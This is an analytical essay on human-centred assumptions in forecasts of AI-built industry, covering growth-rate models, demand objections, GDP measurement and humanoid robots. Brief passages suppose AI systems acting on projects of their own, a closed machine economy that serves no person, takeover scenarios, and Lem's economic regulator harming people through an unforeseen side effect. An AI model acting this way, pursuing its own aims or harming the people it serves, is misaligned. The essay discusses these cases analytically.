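# Human-centred assumptions in forecasts of what advanced AI would physically build

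## What makes a forecast of AI construction human-centred

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often describe what AI systems would physically build, such as robot factories, power plants, spacecraft and even swarms of solar collectors around the Sun. Forecasters have only one industrial civilization to study, and humans built it for themselves, so details of human bodies, wants and economic history slip into the forecasts. Some of these details would apply to any builder. Removing the ones that would not apply to a machine can change estimates of how fast an AI-run economy would grow, or descriptions of the dangers it would bring.

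In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (August 2026), for example, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Binder uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do human work at a competitive price. Such an AI could operate robots, which could build more factories and more robots, so the growth would compound. Binder starts from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, and, without adding any new technology, calculates how fast the system could expand if all its output went into expansion.

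The result is a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate g it equals ln 2 divided by g, so a rate of 0.69 per year means doubling every year, and a rate of 2 per year means doubling about every four months. Binder's figure is not far out of line with other evidence. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* uses comparable industries to estimate a doubling time of 10 to 16 months for the output of mature robot designs, though the research group does not know whether the comparison makes this estimate too optimistic or too pessimistic.

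The 2017 numbers reflect many facts about humans, which the third part of Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, tries to identify. A mining company buys lunch for its miners, puts driver cabs in its vehicles, gives its managers offices, and has someone run the payroll system. Firms buy machines that last thirty years because tying up money in them costs little at real interest rates of about 5%. The tables also record everything in dollars, at prices that depend on human wages, and people consume about four-fifths of the output in the economy they describe. When Binder leaves out several of these facts and also lets management and production methods change, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. Binder is most confident about removing offices and personnel services, and less confident in the figures for cheaper, shorter-lived machines.

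### Definition and kinds

An anthropocentric assumption is a premise about what AI would build that holds for humans and that a forecaster applies to machines without a separate reason. The premise may turn out to be true, but assuming it without that reason is still a fault. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) explains that cognitive psychologists use a related term, "anthropocentric thinking", for the habit of reasoning about unfamiliar species or processes by analogy to humans.

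Anthropomorphism is narrower than human-centredness. It means attributing a human mind, feelings or motives to something that is not human, as when a forecaster expects robots to resent their unpaid labour. Assuming that a driverless truck will still have a cab is human-centred but not anthropomorphic, because it attributes no feelings to the truck but keeps a feature designed for human drivers that the truck may not need.

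Using human history as evidence does not in itself make a forecast human-centred, and it is often sound. Binder relies on American data on the ground that manufacturing processes are broadly similar in any industrial economy, and the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* checks this against other wealthy countries, with comparable results. An aluminium smelter needs a lot of electricity whoever runs it, so data on its electricity use would still apply in an economy run by AI. The same tables also include lunches, and there is no similar reason to assume an AI-run economy would need those.

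The assumptions fall into five kinds. Needs are the things humans must have or like to consume, such as food, air and housing. Bodily form covers whatever people have shaped to fit a person, such as staircases, tool handles and robots with two legs and five fingers. Binder notes that factories demand dexterity today because every process developed around workers with hands, and that a robot's tool could be attached directly to its arm, so the robot would not need to grip it. Motives include ambition, revenge and the love of a frontier, and assumptions about them can be both anthropocentric and anthropomorphic. Assumptions about timescale and size come from human lives and human reach, such as how long an investor will wait or whether a machine is big enough to stand beside. Units of measurement are the easiest to miss. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy, adds up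 goods at market prices, and Binder declines to convert the forecast into GDP because an economy in which machines make everything would radically change those prices.

### The substitution test

Replacing the human in a premise with a machine, and asking what still supports it, shows whether the premise is more than habit. There are four possible supports. Physics may require what the premise describes of any builder. Competition may reward it, whatever the competitors want. Existing infrastructure may make it necessary, since a machine economy would have to start with the roads, grids and factories that humans leave it. Humans may also require it through laws, orders or the way they train the machines. A premise with any of these supports stays in the forecast for that reason, and only while the reason holds. Physics will not change, but inherited infrastructure will constrain machines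 less as they rebuild it, and instructions matter only while machines follow them.

A driverless truck has no physical need for a cab with a seat and a windscreen, and competition favours leaving them out because they use material and add weight. Existing infrastructure would keep cabs in use for a few years, since current trucks have them and will keep them until the trucks wear out. A law requiring a place for a human to take over would keep them in use longer. Cabs therefore make sense in a forecast of early automation but need a special explanation in a forecast of machines that robots design for robots.

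A forecast that advanced AI would collect sunlight can be justified on physical grounds wherever sunlight takes fewer resources to use than the alternatives. Any machine that does work uses energy, and sunlight is an abundant source. An agent wants final goals for themselves and instrumental goals because they help it reach something else, and energy is useful for almost any final goal. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) quotes a thought experiment in which someone finds an alien machine that harvests and distributes energy efficiently. That person could recognize it as a designed object without any idea of what the aliens wanted. A forecast that the AI would build today's solar panels needs a separate check of each feature, because their frames, glass and decades of expected service suit today's sites and buyers.

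The space colony forecast is only partly human-centred. Air, crops and living quarters serve human needs, so an AI would build them only if humans told it to. An AI might still expand into space without them, since space holds matter and energy that a machine could use. *Unpredictability of AI* also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who doubted that the world after superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would be unpredictable. Bostrom's example of something one might predict was a spherical "colonization wave" that spreads at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and such a wave would not need human colonists.

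### Warnings about projection

Worries about this sort of mistake predate the present debate on AI. In *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 book on the future of technology, the Polish novelist Lem made fun of forecasters who extend each new technology in a straight line. Nineteenth-century artists drew a world full of balloons, and writers of Lem's own day filled space with "ships" that had watch officers and helmsmen. Lem saw a similar mistake in the search for other civilizations, where astronomers assumed that every civilization develops technically, as ours did, and grows exponentially until it either produces visible engineering on the scale of stars or collapses. Lem accepted the first assumption for lack of contrary evidence, but suggested that exponential growth might last less than twenty thousand years, which is brief in astronomical terms. In what Lem admitted was speculation, the book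 also imagines beings on a very unstable planet who redesign themselves to fit their surroundings and leave the planet alone. If this does not look like intelligence to us, Lem wrote, that is a sign of "our anthropocentrism".

About machines Lem was blunter. Myths of a machine revolt share a "common anthropomorphic denominator", and no revolt would take place. Yet Lem did not find the machines harmless. The book describes an automatic regulator of a national economy that tries to hold living standards steady and notices that births decline as more people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. It promotes the medicine. It has no knowledge of the genetic damage behind the correlation and no ill will towards anybody. Taking human motives out of a forecast, in other words, does not automatically make the forecast more comforting. (Lem was not immune to human yardsticks either. The book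 gives a hypothetical "intelligence amplifier" an IQ of 10,000, on a scale that psychologists built by testing people.)

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, tried to explain why the habit is so hard to break. Humans evolved to predict other humans by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and they still get answers this way when the mind they are predicting is nothing like their own. Yudkowsky's example is the covers of old pulp magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never wondered what a giant insect finds attractive. If challenged, the artist might answer that advanced aliens would re-engineer themselves to prefer soft skin, but this repeats the mistake, because a creature that likes hard shells has no reason to want the change. A forecaster could use the same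 kind of argument to defend putting balconies on a robot city.

The chapter's best evidence is an experiment that Barrett and Keil published in 1996. Their subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which God saved people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors on every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same error, though to a significantly lesser degree. Because the experiment tested how people handle stories, it bears more directly on stories about an AI taking over the world than on Binder's arithmetic about steel purchases.

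Yudkowsky also argued that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so there is no reason to expect an AI to resemble us by default. He seems right about the space, but the argument is weaker for systems that learn from human writing, which might well be more like us than a mind picked at random.

The opposite error is to think of AI as a mere machine and so conclude that a mind unlike ours cannot work. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this "mechanomorphism". Garry Kasparov declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him at chess, but he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue lacked the intuition that Kasparov thought the game required, but it found the strong moves by search. The supplement compares Kasparov's mistake to expecting a robotic arm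 to fail because it has no blood. A forecaster makes much the same mistake by treating an automated factory as a human factory with the people missing.

Rao's essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* argues that the people who warn about AI are themselves projecting human traits onto it. In Rao's view, they take ill-defined traits such as "intentionality" and "general intelligence", attach "super" to them, and then fear the result. They extrapolate from things one can count, such as how many moves ahead a program looks, though even a printed bus timetable covers more future events than its readers could work out, and it doesn't think. Rao argues that talk of a superintelligent agent makes sense only if there is something it is like to be that agent, some coherent experience of a world. Rao saw no sign of this in GPT-3, a language model of the time, and thought a robot with a body was a more promising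 candidate. One reader asked in reply whether nobody would ever build such robots with the ability to plan, invent and recover from failed plans, or whether they would be harmless for some reason.

The reader's question exposes a weakness in Rao's complaint when it is applied to forecasts of construction. A machine that pours concrete and makes more machines changes the landscape whether or not it experiences anything, just as Deep Blue needed no inner life to win at chess. But part of the complaint still applies. Many scenarios feature one unified agent with one ambition, and *AI Risk Skepticism* reports a similar objection, that the assumption of a fairly singular and coherent AI that reasons about its goals may itself come from the human mind. An AI-run economy could just as well consist of many systems with no common plan.

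### Exploratory engineering

If introspection is a poor guide to what machines would build, forecasters need another method. One candidate is exploratory engineering, which means working out from known physics whether and how someone could build a future technology. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, July 2026) argues for more of it. The essay begins with predictions like Ajeya Cotra's that AI will probably have molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that approach the speed of light a year or two after it takes over invention. Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable such an AI might be, but hardly at all about how difficult these technologies are to make. GDP is not much help, since we could not infer from even a hundredfold rise in world output whether humans had reached the stars.

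Epoch AI proposes three steps. The first is to choose a technology and define it concretely, for instance as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local material and launches them onward. The second is to state assumptions about how many workers the AI is equivalent to, how fast it runs and what equipment it can move. The third is to estimate how long the AI would take to develop the technology, or what resources it would need. Epoch AI says it knows of only one public attempt that makes the AI assumptions explicit, Binder's design of a minimal solar power system for an economy rich in robot labour, which could double in weeks.

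Epoch AI gives two examples of this sort of reasoning succeeding. In one, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, that liquid fuel could carry a rocket there and gunpowder could not. His argument uses no facts about human beings. It rests on an equation in which the speed a rocket gains equals the speed of its exhaust times the natural logarithm of its full mass divided by its empty mass. Escaping the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres per second. Hydrogen and oxygen give an exhaust speed of roughly 4.4 kilometres per second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn. With gunpowder, which gives an exhaust speed of around 1 kilometre per second, the ratio is over 70,000.

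The other success is Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 plan for three satellites, fixed above the equator, that would relay radio and telephone signals around the world. He was about 19 years early, and engineers still use the orbit, which he worked out from physics. His article also gave the stations living quarters and a crew, but he included the crew out of habit, and it never flew.

Epoch AI concedes that it chose these two examples to make its point, and that a full record of failed attempts might look much less favourable. Two successes are little evidence of how often such attempts fail. The essay's better defence is that exploratory engineering is easier than prediction, since it only has to show that a plausible route exists and need not give a date.

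A harder objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, any more than a beginner at chess can predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI answers with a lower bound that doesn't require such a model. If a billion AIs, each at least as good as the top human experts, could develop nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the billion experts probably could not, the dispute at least narrows to which further abilities would make the difference. But the bound sets only a minimum. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that any route to catastrophe we can now describe in detail takes no superhuman intelligence to find, and the same must hold for routes to a factory or a probe. The bound does not cover what a superintelligence would build by routes we cannot describe.

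Human assumptions can get into Epoch AI's own procedure as well. The technologies on its list, from Dyson spheres to uploaded brains, are there because people dream of them or fear them, and proof that machines could build one gives no reason to think they would. The procedure also measures the AI workforce in human units, as "drop-in remote worker replacements". Epoch AI wants researchers to vary that assumption, for example with AIs that work a hundred times faster than people, but this doesn't change which technologies are on the list.

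## Human consumption as the purpose of economic growth

Factories today exist because people want the goods they ultimately help produce. A steelworks sells to a maker of car parts, which sells to a carmaker, which sells to a family. If the output of an AI-run economy doubled every year, it could run short of human buyers, because people without wages couldn't buy it and people who already have plenty might not want to. If growth depends on human buyers, their demand limits it, and calculations about steel and electricity will miss that limit. But if growth can continue without them, the need for a human buyer is an anthropocentric assumption that is easy to make without noticing. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to having worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything that humans do.

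### The industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots make more factories and robots, so physical production accelerates rapidly. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides this process into three stages.

Davidson and Hadshar's forecast begins with AI systems directing human workers. The AI monitors workers through phones or other sensors they wear, tells them how to do their tasks better, and plans the work of whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Each worker would produce roughly twice as much, better organization would triple the output of firms, and the number of manual workers would double as office jobs disappeared. These workers would still earn wages, so at this stage it is fairly easy to explain who would buy the output.

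Robots then take over the physical work. A network of factories can make the parts for the machines that build the next factories, so no single robot has to copy itself. Forethought estimates that the robot population would at first double in about a year. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about half of the physical capital it used. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce value equal to the capital, and better management by AI could shorten this. A rougher calculation assumes a $100,000 robot that does the work of six ordinary labourers and so earns $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories in a hurry raises the estimate to about a year.

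The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things, on the principle that small objects are quicker to make. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the fastest doubling time for robots. They set aside bacteria, which can double in hours, as perhaps too simple to build the complex machines that growth "valuable to humans" would require. Under this human-centred condition, the machines must be able to supply a modern economy. A machine that only had to copy itself could be simpler and might multiply faster.

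### The von Neumann growth rate

Binder's calculation from the previous section concerns the robot factories of the middle stage. It starts from government input-output tables, a method Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The maximum growth rate it calculates, with all output reinvested, is called the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann.

Suppose an economy makes only one product, which serves as both raw material and equipment. Each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents' worth of the product as material and 10 cents' worth to replace worn-out equipment, leaving a surplus of 40 cents. Each dollar of yearly output also requires 50 cents' worth of equipment in place. If the whole surplus becomes new equipment, the stock of equipment grows at 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8 per year, and output grows with it. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by 0.8, about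 10 months. If the owners reinvest half the surplus and people consume the rest, the growth rate falls to 0.4 per year, and both output and consumption double about every 21 months.

A real economy needs the same sum for every product at once. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* works with 398 sectors, and its balance, leaving out foreign trade, is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx + c

where x lists the output of every sector. Ax is what the sectors use up as inputs, Dx replaces what wears out, and gBx is the new equipment and buildings they need in order to grow at rate g. The last term, c, is what households consume. To get the maximum rate, Binder sets c to zero and looks for a mix of industries that can all grow at the same pace. A theorem about tables of positive numbers guarantees that only one such mix exists, and g is its growth rate.

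People are both workers and consumers in this economy. Binder replaces the workers with robot bodies, at $30,000 each, and computing time in data centres, and adds one sector to make the robots and another to run the data centres. Production methods, equipment lifetimes and the chip supply chain stay the same. Binder also removes the consumers, then adds them back in the last step. The table gives the yearly growth rate as each complication is added to those above it, with the doubling time in brackets. Binder expects a robot economy's growth rate to fall between those in the two columns.

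| Included in the calculation | Round-the-clock staffing, realistic downtime | Every hour of the week, no downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction lags | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Human consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

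The cost of robots hardly matters, because a robot that replaces labour at $30 an hour and works around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. Construction lags matter more, because a factory's steel and concrete produce nothing while it is being built, and an economy that grows at 0.8 a year would more than double in a two-year wait. The faster the economy grows, the more a given lag slows it, so Binder repeats the calculation until the growth rate and the effect of the lag are consistent. The table assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. That is optimistic by today's standards, since most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

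Ores are a minor problem. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed two or three times as much equipment per tonne, and other mines needed 50% more, the growth rate would drop by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem, because building an economy four times the present size would use up most of it. If the energy supply were fully electric, the 0.79 in the table would fall to about 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and batteries.

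In the first column, human consumption slows growth about as much as all the physical obstacles together. The fastest-growing economy makes hardly anything for people. Machinery rises from 1% of output to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%. Today's economy is very different, so the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long the change would take if people kept consuming as much as they do now. Energy output, which Binder treats as the best single indicator of the economy's size, takes around four years to double and about two more to double again. Even if people consumed 80% of output, the first doubling would take less than six years, before allowing for construction lags.

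In 1945 Leontief used this method to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. But projecting five years ahead for an economy full of people is much easier than projecting a tenfold expansion without them. The calculation also shows only how fast the machines could multiply, not why anyone would let them.

### The demand objection

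In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes a hypothetical island where 100 workers gather fish and coconuts, the only goods, using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. The owners are rich, but each can eat only so much and wants just 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When someone invents nets that fish automatically, the workers all move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper, and output rises. Then an automatic coconut harvester is invented. The workers now earn nothing and buy nothing, while the owners still want only 200 items a day in total. The machines could supply 10,000, so most of them stand idle and nobody has a reason to build more.

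The story depends on several premises, and the first is that people who lose their wages lose their income. The writer Martin Ford has argued for years that the people who rely on jobs are the same people who buy the products. The premise fairly describes what happens under full automation if nobody intervenes. But automation doesn't prevent people from living on dividends, pensions or public payments. Imas suggests a fund that would give everyone a share in the growing income from capital, as Alaska's fund already does with oil money.

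Another premise is that the owners have all they want. Imas doubts this because earlier generations never imagined wanting air conditioning or video games. That doubt seems right for the first few years. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world a wealthy American's standard of living would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every year, it would reach that level in less than four years once the expansion was under way. Even if people wanted a thousand times more than that, supplying it would take only ten more years. New wants can delay satiation, but to keep doing so they would have to grow as fast as the factories, which they have never had to do before.

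Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, state how strong satiation would have to be to prevent growth from accelerating. Economists measure satiation with η (eta), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer. When investment pays well, people save now to consume more later, and in the simplest case their consumption grows at roughly the rate of return divided by η. Estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2. With a return of 80% a year and an η of 2, consumption would grow at 40% a year. If η were 10, it would grow at 8% and take about nine years to double. Trammell and Korinek conclude that where technology keeps improving, no constant value of η can prevent growth from accelerating. To prevent it, η would have to rise without limit, and fast enough, as people got richer. Assuming this isn't absurd for particular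 goods such as fish and coconuts, but it is a strong assumption about everything money can buy.

The island scenario also assumes that the income owners don't spend is not invested either. Imas models this case with an economy where firms produce only what people will buy. Output starts at 100, and 60% of income goes to wages. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so the average is 62 cents. People also spend a fixed 38 whatever they earn. Output is therefore 38 divided by (1 − 0.62), which is 100. AI then cuts the wage share to 5% and prices by 30%, but people want little more than before, so the fixed amount rises only to 40. Average spending falls to 23.5 cents per extra dollar. Output falls by nearly half, to 40 divided by (1 − 0.235), or about 52, even though the economy's machines could produce far more than before.

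Savings usually fund investment, and Imas adds this in a second version. To keep output at 100, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, which Imas considers unrealistic unless many more profitable projects appear. Binder's economy does have such projects, because every robot factory can build another one. But Binder's robot pays for itself in six weeks because its work is worth $30 an hour to someone. If nobody wants what the robot makes, it can still help to build a second robot in the same time, but it earns no money. Whether the owners put their savings into machines therefore depends on whether they, or anyone else, want machines for some purpose other than selling things to people.

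Imas ends up thinking that AI will probably not shrink the economy, since too many premises must hold at once and governments would step in before they all did. Weak demand might still pull growth towards the low end of forecasts. (An older model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, which Imas also discusses, reaches shrinkage by a different route. Wages collapse, so young people cannot save, and the stock of capital runs down over the generations. It too needs the people with the money to prefer spending it.)

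### Machines as customers

The remaining premise is that only humans count as buyers. *Ascended Economy?*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, drops this premise. It describes a hypothetical battery company that replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, each time because this raises profits. An automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries now go into trucks that carry raw materials for other automated firms. If this happened everywhere, the economy could build mines, railways and robots endlessly without benefiting any person.

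The essay reduces this to an example with two firms, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so they could fill the universe with steel and mining robots without any outside customers. Nothing in physics or bookkeeping rules this out. Binder's equation with c set to zero describes the same loop with 398 sectors instead of two.

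Alexander doubts that a closed loop of firms would get started. The first companies had to sell to humans and later ones to companies that sold to humans, so every firm should serve a human want, at least indirectly. A rich person could pay for a closed loop but would have no obvious reason to. One could also start by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million. He also worries that if a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from the nearest human, and each layer slightly misjudges what the one below it wants, the mine may end up serving nobody. The book is weak evidence because the programs only raised a price and didn't cause anything to be built. The concern about layers is stronger, although a firm that drifts too far from what its customers want normally loses them.

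Alexander's question has an easier answer than the essay suggests. An economy keeps going because someone or something with resources wants more output, even if no person would enjoy that output. People already pay for things that nobody consumes in the ordinary sense, such as warships, cathedrals and rockets. A billionaire who spends a fortune on rockets is as much a customer as one who spends it on dinners. An AI with money and a project of its own would be a customer too.

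Human and machine economies might also exist side by side. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Imas and Trammell, describes people selling one another services, such as making coffee, because only humans care whether a human does the work. People also spend some of their wealth on goods from the machines, but much of the machines' spending does not return to people, because machines have no use for such services. People could therefore become a small part of the economy without an economic collapse.

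*Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) proposes that the AI running a fully automated economy should aim at what people want, as shown by what they buy, with each purchase weighted by its price. Human consumption would then be the purpose of growth because people had designed the system that way. The rule is reasonable, but it counts only the wants of people who have money to spend, so it would leave out Imas's unemployed islanders unless someone first gave them an income.

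### Competition and the choice to reinvest

The machines could keep multiplying without human customers, but it is unclear whether their owners would have them do so. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

Binder argues that rivalry would push owners to reinvest their output instead of consuming it. Firms compete for market share, countries for power, and individuals for position. Suppose two countries start out equal, and each could grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half. After two years the first produces more than twice as much as the second, and after five years more than seven times as much. If that output can be turned into drones and shells, the country that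 consumed more may lose its wealth. Binder doubts that a treaty would help for long, because even if the United States and China agreed to stop, they would also have to keep every other country from building the robots.

Part of this argument doesn't depend on human ambition or any other motive. If 99% of the machines belong to owners who reinvest half their surplus, and 1% belong to owners who reinvest all of it, then at the same growth rates of 0.4 and 0.8, the smaller group catches up within twelve years and then pulls ahead. Most of the economy ends up with whoever reinvested most, whether the reason was greed, fear or a mistake in a fund manager's instructions. The same would be true of an AI owner with no competitive feelings.

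The arithmetic depends on three conditions. There must be several independent owners, because a single government or AI in control of everything would have no rival to fear and could stop growing whenever it liked. Fast growers must be able to keep what they build and go on buying land and ore, which taxes or property law could prevent. Being smaller must also be dangerous, or at least unpleasant. In Binder's example, the country that consumes half its surplus still doubles its output every 21 months, and it could live very well in second place if it had weapons that could deter an attack.

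Countries compete now, yet private investment in the United States is only about 18% of GDP. That doesn't settle whether competition would force owners to reinvest in an economy with robots. Extra factories are of little use today without extra workers to run them, so the reward for outsaving a rival is small. With robots the reward would be much larger, and it seems likely that some owners would pursue it. The claim that competition forces reinvestment fits a world with many armed or ambitious owners and no authority above them, but it is too strong as a general rule because it fits poorly where there is a single owner or a treaty that works.

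### Human-made goods

Another objection is that people will keep spending, but on services provided by other people. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and audiences still pay to watch humans play. If people insist on human teachers, nurses and musicians, the supply of human workers might limit growth however many robots there are.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how tight this limit would be. Let f be the fraction of tasks that have value only when a human does them, and suppose that everything else becomes free and unlimited. The value of total consumption is still limited, because people want some of both. How far it rises depends on ρ (rho), a negative number that is further below zero when the two are poorer substitutes for each other. If the supply of human services stays the same, the total rises by a factor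 of f to the power 1/ρ. But people who lose other jobs can move into human services, which multiplies their supply by 1/f.

If f is a quarter and ρ is −2, which Erdil and Besiroglu regard as pessimistic, free machine goods double the value of consumption and the movement of workers multiplies it by four, for an eightfold rise. If f is 10%, the increase is 32-fold. If ρ is also raised to −0.4, which they find more realistic, it is about 3,200-fold. They conclude that a taste for human-made things is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year.

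Their conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Their preferred value of f, 5 to 10%, is a judgement, and in the pessimistic case growth would reach 30% a year only if the entire eightfold rise happened within about eight years. After that, measured growth would again depend on human workers. Still, the calculation shows that a modest preference for human service allows a great deal of growth.

There is also some evidence that the preference is weaker than people suppose. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports three studies with 1,025 participants, some of whom designed computer games with the help of an AI coding agent while others bought them. Games that an AI designed on its own did better than those of the human designers, including professional creatives, and buyers would not pay more when they learned that a human had designed a game. Games are a favourable case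 for AI, though, because the player never meets the designer, whereas people pay for a nurse or a string quartet partly because of the human presence.

Even a strong preference for human work would not necessarily slow growth. *We Won't be Missed* separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential to growth, from supplementary work. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. People may still do some of the supplementary work, but growth follows computing power regardless, and labour's share of income tends towards zero. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar split between machines that make machines and machines that make things for people. If the first kind needs no labour, its numbers can grow exponentially, while consumption grows slowly because the second kind still needs human workers. Someone who looked only at consumption might therefore miss an industrial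 explosion.

### GDP as a human-priced measure

Economic statistics have a similar limitation. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth rate of all goods in the economy, weighted by each good's share of spending. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the rule for consumer goods: if a good accounts for 20% of spending, a 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to real consumption. The weights therefore depend on what buyers will pay, and buyers pay less for what they already have in abundance. The economist Dietrich Vollrath, quoted in *On Not Feeling the AGI*, suggested that explosive growth might "eat itself" in this way. If AI makes one product plentiful much faster than another, the plentiful one gets cheaper, and where people want some of each, spending shifts toward the scarce one.

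For example, suppose an economy has two consumer goods. Robots make household goods and double the quantity every year. Humans provide live music, and the quantity never changes. At the start, people spend half their money on each. Whenever the quantity of household goods doubles, their price relative to music falls to a quarter of its previous level, so spending on them halves relative to spending on music. An index that keeps updating its weights then behaves as follows.

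| Year | Household goods | Live music | Share of spending on household goods | Real consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 133 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 160 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 11% | 178 |
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 3% | 194 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 0.1% | 199.8 |

After ten years, the robots produce a thousand times as many household goods, but real consumption has not quite doubled. It grows by 33% in the first year, about 3% in the fifth and 0.1% in the tenth, although production never slows. These figures are correct because real consumption measures what the goods are worth to people who already have more furniture than they can use.

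The result depends on how fast the price falls. If it fell only by half with each doubling, household goods would keep their 50% share and the index would grow by about 41% every year. The result also depends on who is buying. GDP counts investment as well as consumption, so if owners kept spending half of all money spent on new machines whose number doubled every year, the machines alone would add about 0.35 to the yearly growth rate. GDP would record an industrial explosion as long as somebody kept paying substantial prices for the machines. It would miss most of an explosion whose products had become nearly worthless to the people who set the prices, and it would miss all trade between machines if nobody recorded prices for it.

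In an example from Trammell, a new product makes people better off but slows GDP growth. An economy produces only food, and the quantity grows at 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows at 1%. People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, plus the music, but growth falls from 5% towards 1% as more of their spending goes to music. By the same logic, banning human labour in an automated economy could make GDP soar by removing the slow-growing services that people most want to pay for. Trammell sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or "the human touch", will permanently hold GDP down before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold.

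Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that official statistics would overlook explosive growth. They point out that errors in GDP figures show little consistent bias, and that counting free digital content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. But their argument concerns errors in measuring GDP, and in the two-good economy measured growth is modest even though every figure is correct.

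This somewhat weakens one of Binder's claims. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that economists who expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth must be assuming that full automation will not happen, because otherwise they would be wrong by a factor of ten. That follows if both sides mean physical output, but economists usually mean GDP. GDP growth could rise by only a few points even if factories doubled every year, provided that people soon stopped valuing most of what the factories made. Binder's later article avoids this problem by forecasting only physical output.

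Physical quantities are a better guide than economic value to what AI would build, since a thousandfold increase in factories would change the landscape regardless of what the factories were worth to anyone. Trammell recommends using energy consumption to measure how fast a civilization uses up the resources within its reach, and Binder also tracks energy output through the transition. Kilowatt-hours can be counted without prices, so the total would be the same whether the electricity ran a concert hall or a factory that only made more factories.

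## Human bodies and workplaces in machine industry

Counting kilowatt-hours avoids relying on human prices, but forecasters also need to count the labour that machines would do. Many count humanoid robots, which have two arms, two legs and roughly a person's reach. They estimate how quickly such a robot would pay for itself, and often assume the rest of the factory stays as it was when people worked there.

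### Why forecasters count humanoids

Existing ladders, valves and power tools fit human bodies, so a robot of the same shape could use them unchanged. Forethought expects many early robots to be humanoids for this reason, but it also expects large efficiency gains once robots and their equipment no longer have to suit people.

Humanoids also simplify forecasts, because if a robot can do everything a worker does, the forecaster needs only the robot's price and the worker's wage. *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that humanoids are probably not the best way to automate physical work. Anyone automating deliveries, for example, would build self-driving vans rather than humanoids to drive ordinary ones. Binder deliberately uses humanoids as a conservative case, since a machine designed for a particular job should be able to do it at least as cheaply as a humanoid.

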